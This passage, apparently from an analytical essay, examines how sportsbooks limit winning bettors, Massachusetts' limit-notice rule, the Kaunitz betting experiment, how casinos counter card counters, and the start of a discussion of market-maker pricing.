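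Accounts in profit were about 2.6 times as likely to be restricted as accounts in loss, but about 92% of profitable accounts had no restriction. Many of those customers had probably just been lucky over a small number of bets. Accounts that are only £1 ahead also count as profitable, and a sportsbook has no reason to worry about them.

More than half of the restricted accounts had lost money overall. A skilled bettor can have a long losing run, or can beat the closing line by less than the sportsbook's margin and still lose. An arbitrageur always loses one of the two bets, so their account at one sportsbook may show a loss while another sportsbook pays out the winnings. Some restrictions may also have been mistakes or had nothing to do with skill. Lifetime profit doesn't show why an account was restricted, because it includes bets placed before and after the restriction.

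Removing all the restricted accounts would lower the overall share in profit only slightly, from 25.4% to 24.5%, because so few accounts are restricted. Someone who studied only unrestricted British accounts would therefore get a nearly correct estimate of how many customers are ahead.

Estimating restricted customers' share of the money staked from their share of accounts could be badly wrong, and neither regulator published the amounts staked. Suppose the average unrestricted account stakes £500 a year and the average restricted one would have staked £10,000 under normal limits. The restricted accounts, 4.31% of the total, would then account for about 47% of the money. If they would have staked only £500 each, they would account for 4.31% of it. The Massachusetts commission's staff suggested asking operators for the number of bets and the amount staked on each account. This would help to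 fill the gap, though the data would include only what limited customers were allowed to stake, not what they would have staked without the limits.

In June 2025, the commission asked for new figures on the same accounts to see whether sportsbooks adjust limits when a customer's betting changes. Most stake factors had stayed the same over the six months since the first request, even where closing line value had changed substantially.

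Limits that are never reviewed are a particular problem for customers who were only lucky. Any group a sportsbook picks out for unusually high closing line value will include some people whose odds happened to move the right way, and their later figures will tend to fall back towards the average. The commission's staff suggested requiring operators to review every limited customer by hand every six months. But a customer who can stake only a few dollars may place very few bets in that time, and an operator could reasonably ignore a change in their figures based on so little evidence.

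### Operators' reasons and bettors' complaints

Zochodne's *Massachusetts May Force Sportsbooks to Explain Why They Limit Some Bettors* reports that operators describe limits as a way to manage risk and protect the integrity of sport. The integrity argument is clearest for minor events. If a player would lose a match on purpose for $20,000, a bribe is profitable only if the briber can win more than that by betting on the result, which a low maximum bet makes harder. This justifies low limits for everyone who bets on the match, but it doesn't explain why a sportsbook would take $500 from one customer and $5 from another, unless it suspects the second of having inside information or helping to fix the result.

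Bonuses create a different risk. Suppose a customer uses a $50 free bet, which pays the winnings but not the stake, on an outsider at odds of 5.00. They then bet $164 of their own money on the favourite at another sportsbook, at 1.22. Whoever wins, the customer makes about $36. A sportsbook that offers free bets to attract regular customers gains nothing from someone who does only this. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's guidance bars operators from using restrictions to escape an offer they have already made. Once a customer has started to qualify for a free bet, the operator must not make the remaining qualifying bets harder to place by lowering the customer's stake factor.

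Risk management is the broadest reason sportsbooks give for limiting bettors, and the hardest to distinguish from a dislike of winners. In one notice quoted by Legal Sports Report, DraftKings attributed a limit to "internal risk management purposes" after activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency." This means the customer seemed to be betting when the odds were wrong, which is the main way to win in the long run.

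Some sportsbooks want skilled bettors as customers. According to CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*, a founder of Prime, a small sportsbook, told the Massachusetts regulator that skilled bettors "are working for us, in a way," because their bets reveal which of Prime's odds are weak.

Bettors object to both the limits and the secrecy about them, and regulators have so far done more about the secrecy. In Britain, Rhodes wrote that the commission could not tell operators how to manage their commercial liabilities, and that being a successful bettor is not a characteristic protected by discrimination law. But Rhodes did want operators to explain, before a customer deposits money, how, when and why they might restrict an account. Another concern was that restrictions might lead people to use illegal sportsbooks or open several accounts.

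Stronger rules could restrict how sportsbooks limit customers. Australia has a minimum bet rule, which, according to Racing Post, entitles customers to place a bet large enough to win a specified amount. The staff of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission suggested studying a cap on the percentage of customers an operator may limit, as well as proportionate limits, under which an operator could raise limits only as far above the default as it had lowered others below it. For example, if the default stake factor were 100, an operator could still cut a winner's factor by 99%, to 1, but could then raise a favoured loser's to no more than 199, just under double the default.

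### The Massachusetts notice rule

Massachusetts has adopted a milder measure, which lets operators limit anyone but requires them to explain why. In December 2025, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission considered two drafts, according to its minutes. The first required operators only to tell customers promptly about a limit. The second also required them to identify the affected markets and explain the decision. All five commissioners preferred the second, though Nakisha Skinner questioned whether even that was enough. Jordan Maynard, the chair, argued that if operators limited as few people as they claimed, they should be able to tell those people why.

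The commission gave final approval in February 2026, making Massachusetts the first US state to regulate the practice formally. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) describes the rule's requirements. A sportsbook has 48 hours to notify a customer it has limited, and must send a new explanation each time it lowers the limit. It must also write to customers it limited before the rule existed, and to those whose limits followed them from another state. A phrase such as "due to a business decision" is not a sufficient explanation. Sportsbooks must keep the notices so the commission's staff can audit them.

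The rule took effect on 1 June 2026, and some bettors received explanations for limits imposed months or even years earlier. Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited*, found the early examples unpromising and called one DraftKings letter uninformative. Legal Sports Report observed that the notices gave a general category of behaviour but not necessarily the actions behind the sportsbook's conclusion. For instance, a customer accused of targeting market inefficiency cannot tell whether the sportsbook objected to one bet at outdated odds or to many good bets.

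Researchers could still use the stored notices, which would identify the customers a sportsbook had limited, the markets affected and the stated reasons. The first step of Heckman's correction requires this kind of record of exclusions, though researchers would also need data on how the same customers had bet.

At a meeting on 5 November 2026, the commission reviewed an allegation by its enforcement staff that Fanatics had failed to notify 132 customers whose betting it had limited. Mullan (2026) reports in *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* that the alleged failures took place between 29 July and 7 September. The meeting papers contained no final finding or penalty. Without knowing how many customers Fanatics limited in that period, we can't tell what share of them it allegedly failed to notify.

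## What account limits do to a bettor's measured returns

*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) shows what account limits do to the returns of someone with a winning method, which regulators' counts of limited accounts don't show. The three researchers tested their football betting method on past odds, then with imaginary bets, and finally with real money until sportsbooks' limits made them stop.

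### A rule for finding generous odds

The method uses the average of many sportsbooks' odds, instead of forecasts, to estimate the true chances and to identify a single sportsbook whose odds are well above that average. The inverse of the average odds is the *consensus probability*.

The team compared this probability with the results of 479,440 matches played between 2005 and 2015, using up to 32 sportsbooks' final odds for each. The consensus probability tracked the results very closely, but for home and away wins it was roughly three percentage points too high, because the odds include the sportsbooks' margin. The betting rule subtracts five points, to cover the margin and leave some profit:

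bet if the highest odds > 1 ÷ (consensus probability − 0.05)

Suppose the odds on a home win average 2.20, so the consensus probability is 45.5%. Subtracting five percentage points leaves 40.5%, which corresponds to odds of 2.47, so the rule allows a bet only at odds above that. If one sportsbook offers 2.50 and the true chance is 42%, a bet there returns an average of 0.42 × 2.50, or $1.05 per dollar staked.

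Subtracting a fixed five percentage points makes the rule far stricter for outsiders. When the average odds are 1.30, the rule requires 1.39, only 7% more, but when they are 10, it requires 20. The rule therefore mostly picked favourites and teams in close matches, at average odds of about 2.3, and almost never picked draws.

The team chose five points after trying values from one to ten on past matches, so its result for those matches is probably too good. The effect should be small, because the team adjusted only one number and had tens of thousands of bets.

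### From past odds to real money

| Test | Bets | Profit at $50 a bet | Reported return | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% | 0.5 points |
| Odds one to five hours before the match, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% | 1.4 points |
| Paper trading, 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% | 6 points |
| Real money, 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 8.5% | 7 points |

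The standard errors are estimates, based on a standard deviation of about $1.15 for a $1 bet at odds of around 2.3.

Chance can't plausibly explain the first two results. In the closing-odds test, betting on random outcomes at the highest odds on offer lost 3.3% on average, so the rule did nearly seven percentage points better. But closing odds are available only until just before kick-off, and a bettor could not have relied on getting them. The team therefore wrote programs to collect odds as they changed and simulated bets placed at least an hour before each match.

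That second test still assumed anyone could have bet at every price in the database. A rule that selects unusually high odds will also pick up recording errors. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023), which corrected an earlier study of tennis betting, traced much of the reported profit to a single bet at mistakenly long odds.

*Paper trading* means recording imaginary bets at current prices. Each time its system recommended a bet, Kaunitz's team checked the sportsbook's website and recorded the bet only if the odds were still available. About 30% of the odds had already changed. The team then reran its simulation with a random 30% of matches removed, and the method still made money.

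The most generous odds are probably the quickest to disappear, because they are the most likely to attract other bettors or to be mistakes that the sportsbook soon corrects. Suppose the recommended bets have an average edge of 9.9%. If the 30% that vanish average 26%, the rest average only 3%. Paper trading allows for this, because it counts only odds that were still on the website. Its return was lower than the simulation's, but with so few bets the difference could easily be luck.

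In the final test, a person placed $50 bets over about five months and won 47.2% of them. The reported return of 8.5% doesn't quite match the other published figures, since a profit of $957.50 on 265 bets of $50 is a return of 7.2%. A return of 8.5% would imply an average stake of about $42.50. Limits on some bets could explain the lower stake, but the team describes the bets as $50 throughout.

### Why the experiment ended

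A few months into the real-money test, sportsbooks began to manually review, reduce or refuse the team's bets, and the team gave up. Screenshots show maximum stakes of about $24 at William Hill, $11.11 at Interwetten, $10.45 at Betway and $1.25 at Sportingbet. A William Hill spokesperson told the technology news site DIGIT that the company restricts betting "in a small number of cases", for reasons including bonus abuse.

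The 265 bets are too few to establish that the method makes money. With a standard error of seven points, a return of 8.5% is compatible with a true return from about −6% to +23%. Paper trading and real betting together returned 6.2% on 672 bets, and the team calculated that random betting would do at least as well about one time in eleven (p = 0.089), which misses the usual standard of one in twenty. The main evidence for the method therefore comes from the simulations.

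If the true return were 3.5%, as in the closing-odds test, the team would have needed about 4,300 bets for its measured return to be two standard errors above zero. At the pace of the real-money test, that would have taken nearly seven years. Even a true return of 8.5% would have required about 730 bets, or 14 months. The sportsbooks' limits therefore helped restrict how strong the evidence could become. The sample was also small because the team had nobody placing bets full-time and missed many opportunities. Its simulation had found about ten times as many bets over a similar period.

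Kaunitz and colleagues also acknowledge that the limits probably made their sample of matches non-random. The recorded return is too low if sportsbooks were quickest to refuse the best bets, but it may be too high if they imposed limits sooner when the team was winning, just as closing accounts after a win inflated their returns in the coin-toss example. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

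The betting had other drawbacks besides account limits. On the page that hosts their code, the researchers write that they would still make such bets "if the bookies did not block our accounts", but that the money was not worth the time. Their profit was about $190 a month. One sportsbook also closed its website while holding €90 of the team's money, roughly a tenth of the real-money profit.

### How a cap lowers the return on money staked

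A cap that applies mainly to a bettor's best bets can reduce the percentage return as well as the dollar profit. Suppose a bettor wants to stake $50 on each of 100 bets, 60 with a 1% edge and 40 with a 10% edge.

| Treatment | Money staked | Expected profit | Return on money staked | Average edge per accepted bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $5,000 | $230 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| $5 cap on all 100 bets | $500 | $23 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
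| $5 cap on the best 40 | $3,200 | $50 | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Refusal of the best 40 | $3,000 | $30 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The bettor is equally good at finding bets in all four cases. Capping only the best 40 bets cuts the return on money staked by about two-thirds, even though the bettor makes more money than with a cap on all 100. The general relationship is:

return on money staked = average edge + covariance of stake and edge ÷ average stake

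With the best 40 bets capped, the covariance between stake and return is −$0.97 and the average stake is $32. The return on money staked is therefore about 3 percentage points below the 4.6% average return per bet, or about 1.6%. When all stakes are equal, the covariance is zero and the two measures agree.

A single stake factor could produce this pattern without anyone judging individual bets. In the earlier example, a factor of 0.01 allowed $100 on an NFL game but only $5 on one player's statistics. Someone who wants to stake $50 on each would be limited only on the player bet. If the sportsbook's odds on players are less reliable than its odds on games, the factor limits the bets where the bettor's edge is likely to be largest.

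The cap also makes skill harder to detect. If all the bets are at roughly even odds, the uncapped bettor needs about 1,900 of them for the return on money staked to reach two standard errors above zero. With the best 40% of bets capped at $5, the bettor needs about 24,000, because the expected return is smaller and most of the money is staked on fewer bets, which makes the result noisier.

Someone with the full betting history can avoid this problem by giving every accepted bet equal weight, which recovers the 4.6%. Refused bets are also useful evidence, because a football match goes ahead whether or not the sportsbook takes the bet, whereas a card counter's unplayed hands have no results. A bettor who records the odds, the stake requested and the stake accepted can calculate the return the bets would have earned at full stakes, which measures the bettor's skill, and the return at the accepted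 stakes, which shows what that skill was worth at that sportsbook.

### Posted odds and available profits

Economists generally call a betting market *efficient* if bettors can't use the available information to earn unusually high returns. Kaunitz's team concluded from its results that the football betting market is inefficient. But bookmakers offer their posted odds only to certain people, and only up to a certain amount. A method that makes money on past odds may show that some prices were wrong without showing that anyone could have earned the calculated profit.

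*New entry, strategic diversity and efficiency in soccer betting markets* (Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, 2018) compared seven sportsbooks' odds for 2,132 matches in the 2012–13 season, using readings taken no more than 30 seconds apart. The odds appeared to allow arbitrage in 545 matches (25.6%), with an average profit of 1.38% per match. A bettor who staked the same bankroll on each opportunity would have made a total profit of more than seven times that bankroll over the season.

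The profit from the apparent arbitrage opportunities came from the sportsbooks that restrict winners. The researchers separated sportsbooks such as Ladbrokes and William Hill, which change their odds infrequently and limit skilled customers, from those such as Pinnacle, which change their odds often and place few restrictions. Bets at the restrictive sportsbooks gained an average of 16 cents per dollar, while bets at the others lost 2.4 cents. A few winning bets at long odds contributed more than half of that gain. With smaller stakes on long odds, bets at the restrictive sportsbooks gained 4 cents and bets at the others lost 4.7 cents.

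Grant and colleagues argue that restrictive sportsbooks' odds can mislead researchers who test market efficiency. Such a sportsbook may offer generous odds on a popular team to attract customers, knowing that it can restrict anyone who bets only on such offers. Grant and colleagues placed no bets, and their evidence about restrictions comes from messages to customers, press reports and a survey. They can't say how much a new customer could win before being limited.

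A sportsbook can profit even from odds that are wrong enough for a skilled bettor to exploit. *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) works out when this is possible. Suppose a sportsbook offers odds of 1.91 on both teams, but the home team has a 55% chance of winning. A bet on the home team returns an average of about $1.05 per dollar. If 80% of the money is on the visitors, the sportsbook still expects to keep about 10% of all stakes. It expects to lose money only if more than about 74% is on the home team.

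Each extra dollar bet on the home team still costs the sportsbook about five cents, so the sportsbook has a reason to limit people who notice the error. Dmochowski's result applies to a bettor whose stake is too small to affect the sportsbook's total, and whether anyone can exploit such a price in practice depends on betting limits and transaction costs. The example shows only that such prices are possible. In data from 1,139 baseball games, Dmochowski found no sign that sportsbooks had moved their prices away from the true chances to profit from the public's preference for favourites.

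### Later tests

No later study seems to have repeated the real-money experiment at ordinary sportsbooks. A similar rule has remained profitable in tests on past odds, though perhaps less so recently. *A view from the Pinnacle* estimates the true chances from Pinnacle's odds, with the margin removed, and simulates a bet whenever another sportsbook offers better odds than that estimate implies. Over 14 seasons of European football, the 31,247 simulated bets returned 3.6%, close to the expected 3.8%.

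A version based on closing odds returned 1.9% on 6,806 bets from the 2023–24 season onwards, compared with an expected 4.2%. The author suggests that Pinnacle's closing odds may have become less accurate, but says luck could also explain the shortfall. These results support Kaunitz's basic idea with far more bets than the real-money test had. They don't show that a bettor could have kept placing those bets for long, and the author warns that most sportsbooks ban or limit people who bet this way.

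Small simulations are much weaker evidence. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) describes simulated bets on 280 matches at Betfair's odds. One staking method made a profit in 68% of the matches, but removing the six most profitable matches turned the overall return negative.

Two recent studies used real money at venues that match traders with each other. One of them, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), describes a 26-day trial in which an AI model traded with a starting budget of $200 on Kalshi, a market for contracts on future events. The researchers tested whether their strategy could cope with real trading conditions, and did not expect so small a trial to establish reliable profits. Even without account limits, an accurate forecast may earn nothing if few people are offering to trade, or if the gap between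 buying and selling prices is larger than the forecaster's edge.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) compares simulations on past data, paper trading and real trading over the same period. Paper trading results were closer to the real ones than the simulated results were, but still differed from them, and executed trades departed further from the intended ones when real money was used. Some of the gap between simulated and real betting returns would therefore probably remain even if sportsbooks stopped limiting winners.

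## How casinos handle card counters

Casinos can limit skilled players individually, as sportsbooks do, but they can also change the game for everyone. Nevada's casinos have mainly barred card counters. A court stopped Atlantic City's casinos from barring counters on their own authority, so they used more decks and shuffled more often.

### How card counting works

A counter starts from *basic strategy*, the best way to play each hand for someone who ignores earlier cards. It covers when to take another card, stop, double the bet, or split a pair into two hands. Even perfect basic strategy normally leaves the casino a small edge.

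Crockett, host of the podcast *The Economics of Everyday Things*, describes a common way to count cards. Each card from 2 to 6 counts as +1, each 7, 8 or 9 as 0, and each ten, jack, queen, king or ace as −1. The player adds up the values as the cards appear to get the *running count*. After a 5, a 3, a king, a 6, a 9 and a 2, for example, the running count is +3. A positive count means that more high cards than low cards remain in the pack, which favours the player.

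The same surplus of high cards matters more in a small pack than in a large one, so the counter divides by the number of decks left:

true count = running count ÷ decks remaining

In *The Costly Myths About Blackjack Card Counting*, casino consultants Zender and Uyal (2025) give the example of a running count of +6. Dividing it by the number of decks left gives a true count of +1 with six decks, +2 with three and +6 with one. A common rule of thumb is that each point of true count moves the edge half a percentage point towards the player. If the casino starts with an edge of 0.6%, the player is still slightly behind at +1 but about 0.4% ahead at +2.

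The counter then chooses a bet. Counters also depart from basic strategy on some hands, but Zender and Uyal attribute 80% of a professional's advantage to bet size. MacDonald (1994), in *Card Counting in Australia*, shows how this works at Adelaide Casino, where MacDonald was gaming manager. In this example, the dealer reshuffles after dealing four of eight decks:

| Player's edge on the next hand | Hands per 100 | Bet | Expected gain per 100 hands |
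|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 89.5 | A$25 | −A$16.86 |
| 0.35% | 6 | A$500 | A$10.50 |
| 0.85% | 3 | A$1,000 | A$25.50 |
| 1.35% | 1 | A$1,500 | A$20.25 |
| 1.85% | 0.5 | A$2,000 | A$18.50 |

The counter stakes about A$10,738 per 100 hands and gains A$57.89, or 0.54%. Only about one hand in ten is favourable, but the counter places 79% of the money on those hands. With equal bets on every hand, the same player would lose about 0.6%. The entire profit therefore comes from the covariance between stake and edge, which also determined how much capping a sports bettor's best bets reduced the return.

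An Australian casino required a player to make bets of exactly A$25, so his bet size could no longer vary with his advantage. Rose (2000), in *Governments Join War Against Card Counters*, identifies the player as Andrew Scott, who taught card counting, and the casino as Melbourne's Crown, which also shuffled after dealing him only half a deck.

Some counters watch a table without playing and sit down only when the remaining cards favour them. By MacDonald's figures, someone who bet the same amount on only the favourable hands would gain about 0.66%. A rule against varying bets would not stop this, so some casinos don't let new players join until the next shuffle.

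### How bets and shuffling affect the edge

MacDonald also uses a rough formula by Arnold Snyder, a blackjack writer, to compare different games:

% profit = starting advantage + playing advantage + betting advantage + rule advantage

The starting advantage is the expected result from basic strategy alone, which is negative. The playing advantage comes from using the count to decide how to play a hand, and the betting advantage from using it to decide how much to bet. The last term adjusts for the effect of the house rules. For a counter whose highest bet is ten times the lowest, with four of eight decks dealt, MacDonald calculates:

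−0.604 + 0.057 + 1.082 − 0.011 ≈ 0.52%

This matches one entry in MacDonald's larger table, part of which appears below. All the figures are percentages of the money staked.

| Highest bet ÷ lowest bet | 3 decks dealt | 4 decks | 5 decks | 6 decks | 7 decks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
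| 14 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 2.21 |

A counter who only doubles the bet loses money no matter how many decks the casino deals. A counter who multiplies the bet by ten makes a profit of 0.92% when the casino deals six decks, but only 0.52% when it deals four. The counter can recover the difference by raising the top bet to 14 times the lowest, but then risks larger losses and attracts more attention.

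The pattern in this table is more reliable than the exact figures. With the hand frequencies from MacDonald's other example, a counter who bet ten units on every favourable hand and one unit on the rest would break even instead of gaining 0.52%. MacDonald calls the formula very rough and recommends a conservative figure for the top bet because the best counts are rare.

### Nevada after *Beat the Dealer*

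The mathematician Edward Thorp published a winning method in *Beat the Dealer* in 1962. Nevada's casinos tried changing the game in response. On 1 April 1964, the Nevada Resort Hotel Association announced restrictions on doubling bets and splitting pairs, according to *a winning hand*, a UC Irvine Libraries exhibition about Thorp. Dealers would also reshuffle after a couple of deals. These changes raised the house edge for everybody. Customers who had never counted cards stopped playing too, and the casinos restored the old rules.

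Casinos also began replacing the single deck with shoes, boxes that hold four or more decks. Thorp thought this made counting not much harder for anyone who used a plus-and-minus system. But it makes counting less profitable, because a surplus of six high cards gives a true count of +6 with one deck left but less than +1 with eight.

Casinos repeatedly asked Thorp to leave, and they have since done the same to other counters. In a *backoff*, a casino tells a suspected counter to stop playing blackjack or to bet a flat amount. Nevada's casinos may bar counters, but card counting is not cheating under state law, as Hiltzik (1995) explains in *Counters Culture*. Nor can a casino necessarily keep a counter's winnings. Rose (2000), in *Nevada Supreme Court Orders Casino To Pay Card Counter*, describes how the Monte Carlo casino in Las Vegas refused to pay Richard Chen, a counter who had bought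 chips using a false passport. The Nevada Supreme Court ordered the casino to pay him the $40,400 he had won.

Results alone are a slow way to identify a counter. In an eight-hour session of 960 hands, MacDonald's counter would expect to win A$556. MacDonald gives a standard deviation of A$4,464, but that treats every bet as if it were the average bet of A$107. Most of the variation comes from the rare large bets, and including them raises the standard deviation to about A$12,000. For the average win to reach two standard errors above zero, the counter would need:

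(2 × 12,000 ÷ 556)² ≈ 1,900 sessions

At 250 sessions a year, this would take about seven and a half years. With twice the edge and similar swings, it would take about two years. In Hiltzik's article, Snyder estimated that a card counter good enough to make a living might last only about five years before becoming too well known.

Casinos therefore watch how a player bets. Bill Zender, one of the two consultants, counted cards professionally before managing casinos, and claims to have caught 230 counters. He told Crockett that the method was to count along with the player and see whether the next bet rose with the count. In MacDonald's example, the pack favours the player in about six rounds an hour. A player who bets at least A$500 in those rounds and A$25 in the rest will soon stand out from lucky customers, unless they disguise the pattern. Like closing line value, this evidence doesn't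 depend on whether the bets win.

Many people who count cards still lose money to the casino. Zender and Uyal put the number of professionals in North America at 150 to 200, and estimate that about 1,000 other Americans have learned to count at a high level. These semi-professionals lose about 0.5% because they lack the money or nerve to bet enough when the pack favours them. A casino that barred everyone it saw counting might turn away five or more losing players for every winner.

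### New Jersey after the Uston decision

Kenneth Uston, a former stock exchange executive, first played blackjack at the Resorts International casino in Atlantic City in November 1978, when the rules gave card counters little advantage. In January 1979, the state regulator that wrote the rules restricted reshuffling, which greatly improved counters' odds. Resorts barred Uston from its blackjack tables on 30 January. By then he had won $43,000 in about 60 hours, according to TIME's *Americana*.

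In *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a casino could not exclude players for counting cards. Only the regulator could make a rule excluding counters, and the court did not decide whether such a rule would be lawful. It left the ban on Uston in place for 90 days because the regulator might have written different rules had it known that casinos could not bar counters.

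The New Jersey Casino Control Commission amended its blackjack rules effective 2 August 1982, the day before the 90 days ran out. The amendments provided for two procedures that make it harder to predict which cards are coming. In one, the dealer shuffles about a deck of used cards at a time and returns it to marked places among the cards still in the shoe. In the other, the shoe has two compartments, and the first card of each round determines which compartment the hand comes from.

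Hiltzik reports that casino owners responded to the ruling by dealing from eight decks and reshuffling after four. By 2002, the commission's rules allowed a reshuffle after any round and required the dealer to leave about a quarter of the cards out of play. They also let casinos bar anyone who sat out a round from betting until the next shuffle.

In *Uston v. Resorts Int'l Hotel, Inc* (1981), decided by the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, Resorts had conceded that using six decks and shuffling earlier would remove most or all of a counter's advantage. It preferred to bar counters because more shuffling would slow the game. MacDonald's figures suggest that these changes are less effective than Resorts claimed. A counter can still profit when the casino deals only four of eight decks, but only with very large changes in bet size and enough money to survive long losing runs.

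A casino can also choose to reshuffle only when the remaining cards favour the player, which New Jersey courts have allowed. This affects everyone at the table. If the dealer in MacDonald's example could replace every favourable pack with a fresh one, the house edge against someone playing basic strategy would rise from about 0.60% to 0.74%.

New Jersey also allowed casinos to treat counters differently from other players. According to Rose, its Supreme Court upheld regulations that let a casino limit one player to a single hand and a $100 bet while others at the table bet $1,000 on each of several hands. A $100 cap would turn the 0.54% profit of MacDonald's counter, who bets $25 on unfavourable hands, into a loss of about 0.3%. New Jersey's casinos combined changes to the game with the kind of individual cap that sportsbooks use.

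Barring card counters leaves the rules of blackjack unchanged, so anyone can still calculate that a skilled player would beat the game, even though the casino's results show few long-term winners. Adding decks or shuffling more often changes the calculation and makes the game harder for everyone to beat. A sportsbook's exclusions are harder to correct for than a casino's, because nobody can calculate a football team's chance of winning from the rules of football.

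Casinos can also benefit from a game that looks beatable. Steve Forte, a former counter who advised casinos, told Hiltzik that the belief that skill can beat blackjack was the best thing that ever happened to the game. When Hiltzik wrote, blackjack provided nearly half of all table-game revenue, though it had been a minor game 30 years earlier. Most of the people blackjack attracted did not learn to play well. Zender estimated that 80 of every 100 people who bought blackjack books never even learned basic strategy.

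### House edge and hold

The house edge in blackjack depends on who is playing:

| Player | Casino's edge at Adelaide | Zender and Uyal's US estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect basic strategy | 0.604% | 0.69% |
| Average player | About 2.0% | About 1.5% |
| Card counter | −0.54% | About −1% |

The 0.604% figure comes from a simulation of nearly half a billion hands, so chance has little effect on it. Ernie Tuck, a mathematician at Adelaide University, had calculated an edge of 0.785%, but he expressed it as a percentage of the original bet rather than of all the money staked, and he assumed an infinite number of decks. After adjusting for these differences, MacDonald found that the two estimates were almost identical.

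The casino's edge over the average player is less certain because it depends on how badly people play. MacDonald expected fewer than one in ten of Adelaide's customers to play perfect basic strategy. Zender and Uyal's *Steps to Determining an Accurate Mathematical House Advantage for Blackjack* starts with an edge of 0.69% from the rules and adds 0.8 percentage points for a typical customer's mistakes. That makes about 1.5%, but the paper's conclusion gives the total as 1.34%. The figure for the card counter at Adelaide applies only to the betting pattern in MacDonald's example.

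In *Fear and loathing in Las Vegas*, Carlin and Robinson (2009) used an optical system to record 4,394 hands at a real table. In rounds where players held a single hand, those who followed basic strategy won 48.1% of the time and those who departed from it won 36.6%. This gap probably exaggerates how much mistakes reduce the chance of winning, because players are more likely to make one with a difficult hand, such as a total of 16, which usually loses even with correct play.

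The players in that sample won about as much money as they lost, so the casino's edge can fail to show up even over several thousand hands. Carlin and Robinson found no sign that players departed from basic strategy based on the count. But this test could miss someone who used the count only to decide how much to bet, which is how counters make most of their profit.

Casinos also measure *hold*, the share of the chips customers buy that the casino keeps:

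hold = casino's winnings ÷ value of chips bought

Suppose an average customer buys $200 in chips and bets $10 a hand, 60 times an hour, for four hours. The bets total $2,400 because the customer stakes the same chips repeatedly. With a house edge of 2%, the expected loss is $48, so the hold (the loss as a share of chips bought) is 24%. If the customer leaves after one hour, the hold is 6%. Someone who plays perfect basic strategy for four hours has an expected loss of about $14.50, a hold of 7%. A low hold can therefore mean that customers play well or that they leave early.

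Hold also combines the results of winners and losers. A hundred average customers like this one would buy $20,000 in chips and lose $4,800. If a counter then bought $5,000 in chips and won $500, the hold would fall from 24% to about 17%. It would fall by the same amount without the counter if everyone else left after just under three hours. Barring the counter would bring the hold back to 24% without making the game any harder to beat.

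Hold can rise when a casino makes the game easier for counters. In *CASINO-OLOGY*, Zender describes taking over the table games at the Aladdin casino in Las Vegas in 1992, when dealers were dealing four of the six decks before shuffling. After two weeks, he told them to deal five and a half. He reports that both revenue and hold increased, but gives no figures. Less shuffling gave ordinary customers time to play and lose more hands.

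### The cost of countermeasures

Zender argues that casinos lose more by trying to stop counters than they lose to the counters. Zender estimates that dealing half a deck less from a six-deck shoe costs a medium-sized casino about $60,000 a year if machines shuffle the cards and $170,000 if dealers do. A former counter who had studied an Atlantic City casino told Crockett that it was doing five extra shuffles, each of which cost it over $15,000 a year per table.

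MacDonald, whose job was to protect a casino's profits, also considered such measures expensive. According to MacDonald, cutting an eight-deck game to four decks adds about six minutes of shuffling per table per hour, a tenth of the playing time. Suppose ordinary customers bet A$6,000 an hour at each table and lose 2% of it, or A$120. The extra shuffling then costs the casino A$12 per table per hour. The counter in MacDonald's example wins about A$70 an hour, so a casino with more than about six tables would lose money by cutting the shoes at every table to stop one such player.

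The industry-wide figures support the same conclusion. The former counter never made more than $100,000 in a year. If 200 professionals each won that much, they would win $20 million a year in total. By Zender's estimates, roughly 120 to 330 medium-sized casinos would together lose the same amount by dealing half a deck less.

These estimates come mostly from people with an interest in the answer. Zender and Uyal are industry consultants, and Zender's firm sells casinos advice on making more money. Their figure of 150 to 200 professionals comes from a conversation with two former counters at a conference. In estimating costs, Zender also assumes that faster dealing means more revenue, but customers who bring a fixed amount to lose may run out of money sooner.

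More basically, countermeasures affect how many counters there are and how much they win. Without them, existing counters could play longer for higher stakes, and more people might take up counting. Hiltzik cites an expert's calculation that a full-time counter could earn $70,000 to $230,000 a year in 1995 if casinos didn't interfere. MacDonald reports that in Tasmania, where the regulator allowed casinos to change rules and procedures, the number of known counters began growing around 1980 and reached about 30, with total winnings "potentially in the millions of dollars." That is a casino manager's estimate, but it suggests that casinos' efforts to stop counters could partly explain why North America has so few professionals.

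Zender points out that counters never overran the Aladdin, even though it dealt so many of its cards, but the Aladdin also barred them. Hiltzik describes its staff as the most knowledgeable on the Las Vegas Strip about counting, with a library of surveillance tapes going back years. All but one of its shift managers had once played for a living. The Aladdin's experience therefore supports dealing more cards while barring the few professionals, but provides little evidence about what would happen if a casino let them play.

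## How market makers screen out informed traders

A market maker on a stock exchange usually doesn't know whose order it is filling, so it can't turn away informed traders individually, as a casino can with blackjack players whose bets rise with the count. Instead, it can charge every trader for the risk of trading with an informed one, or look for a source of orders that contains few informed traders.

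### The price of not knowing who is informed

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) derives the prices a market maker must set when it cannot tell informed traders from uninformed ones. In a simple case of the model, a share will turn out to be worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. A fraction α of traders know which, and they buy if the value is $101 and sell if it is $99. The others don't know and are equally likely to buy or sell. Everyone trades one share.

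If the market maker sells at price A, it loses 101 − A to an informed buyer and gains an average of A − 100 from an uninformed one. Competition forces it to break even, so:

½α × (101 − A) = ½(1 − α) × (A − 100), which gives A = 100 + α

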